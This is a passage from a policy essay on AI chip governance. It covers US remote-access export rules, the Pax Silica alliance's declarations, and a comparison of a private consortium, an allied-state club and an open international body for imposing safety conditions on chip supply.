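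The exporter must ask the data centre who its customers are and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the exporter knows about a forbidden use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the duty also falls on anyone who later holds the hardware, including American cloud companies abroad and operators that had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The only exemption is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

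A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten separate data centres, or 7,000 in all, and stay below the threshold for this requirement. The threshold also covers sites that are linked to work as one, which makes it harder to split a single large training run this way. A different rule applies if the company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power.

The rule may also be vulnerable in court. The bureau had previously advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over such rentals. Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale therefore doubts that the bureau has the power to impose every part of the rule.

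Even if the rule survives, it regulates customers by nationality, so a company from a permitted country could run a reckless training experiment on the same chips without breaking it. Export controls hold someone responsible for passing computing power to China, but nobody has a comparable duty to check whether other customers use it safely.

### What Pax Silica has agreed

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025. International Business Times UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China* (2026) quotes the official line that it is "not about isolating others", but also cites reports that it is plainly aimed at China. By the second half of 2026, its founding declaration had 24 signatories. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* notes that the declaration doesn't appear to be binding as a treaty would be, and that Taiwan takes part without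 having signed it.

In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on the opportunities of AI. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said at the time that governments shouldn't approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". According to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), he also announced Pax Pass, a plan to speed up approved shipments of AI hardware through Panama.

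The most detailed text so far is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The United States and nine other countries agreed that protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure is a shared task, and resolved to set up working groups. The declaration proposes five, on subjects such as supply chains and security. It contains no production targets, no rule for sharing chips in a shortage and no duty to admit inspectors. Its security aims are to prevent theft, disruption and hostile control, so it doesn't restrict how members use AI.

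The Netherlands belongs to Pax Silica, but neither it nor Taiwan is among the ten signatories to the group's most specific commitment. The Dutch government has authority over ASML, and Taiwan's government has authority over most of TSMC's fabs.

Allies can help write Pax Silica's declarations, but the United States makes the binding decisions alone, and membership doesn't protect a country from American controls. Singapore, the UAE and Israel signed the declaration, and within about a day the United States released the export rule that restricts chips sent to Singapore and the UAE and chips designed in Israel. The Commerce Department may also impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

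| Arrangement | What binds people now | What remains proposed or unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grants | Ten-year limit on expansion in China and three other countries | No rule on who gets the chips |
| US chip tariff | 25% on a narrow group of imports | A broad chip tariff; the fate of the data-centre exemption |
| US–Taiwan agreement | Signed investment and credit commitments, though companies decide on each fab | In May, confirmation of the tariff quotas |
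| November export rule | Licences for destinations, designers and large remote users | Changes after public comment; possible court challenges |
| Pax Silica | No legal duties | Five working groups; Pax Pass |

### Three ways to govern a network

A private consortium would resemble Altman's 2024 plan, and investors, manufacturers and the main buyers would set its terms by contract. A club of allied states could build on Pax Silica. An international body open to all states might inspect fabs as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants, or control production as in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The table compares what each could do if its founders gave it real powers.

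| | Private consortium | Club of allied states | Body open to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast once investors and a manufacturer agree | Fast for declarations, slower for common laws | Slow; the IAEA took nearly four years from proposal to founding |
| Accountability | To owners and main buyers | To member governments, with the United States strongest | To all members, though large powers would want vetoes |
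| Excluded countries | Buy what the main customers leave | Need licences or build their own industry | Could join, but might not afford the chips |
| Safety conditions | Can cut off small customers, hardly its main buyers | Can withhold chips, machines and service from outsiders; weak against the leading member | Can inspect everyone who admits it; weak against a large state that refuses |

The consortium could impose safety conditions quickly, as Nvidia did when it announced compulsory monitoring for foreign neoclouds. But a buyer that had guaranteed most of a fab's orders would be the hardest to refuse, and might also be the company whose AI most needed checking. Outsiders would have little way to find out, because supply contracts are usually secret.

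A club has the strongest practical means of enforcement because its members make the chipmaking machines, the memory and most advanced chips. They could require inspection and safety testing from anyone who wants a fab. Pax Silica hasn't tried this, and its emphasis on opportunity suggests it won't soon. A club would also give China more reason to build a supply chain that nobody outside can inspect. Indonesia, which has large deposits of nickel and silica sand, is also outside Pax Silica, and its buyers now need licences for advanced chips.

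Only a body that included China could verify most of the world's chip production. It would be the best of the three at enforcing a limit on dangerous AI, but it is also the least likely to exist before the next generation of fabs opens. Even the IAEA can't force a state to comply. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

The most practical approach is probably for a club to write rules that let others join later. Members could submit their own fabs to the same inspections as newcomers' fabs, reserve a small share of chips for countries and researchers who can't outbid the cloud companies, and admit any state that accepts the terms. The United States would have to give up some of its freedom to change the rules alone, and it has shown no sign of wanting to do so.
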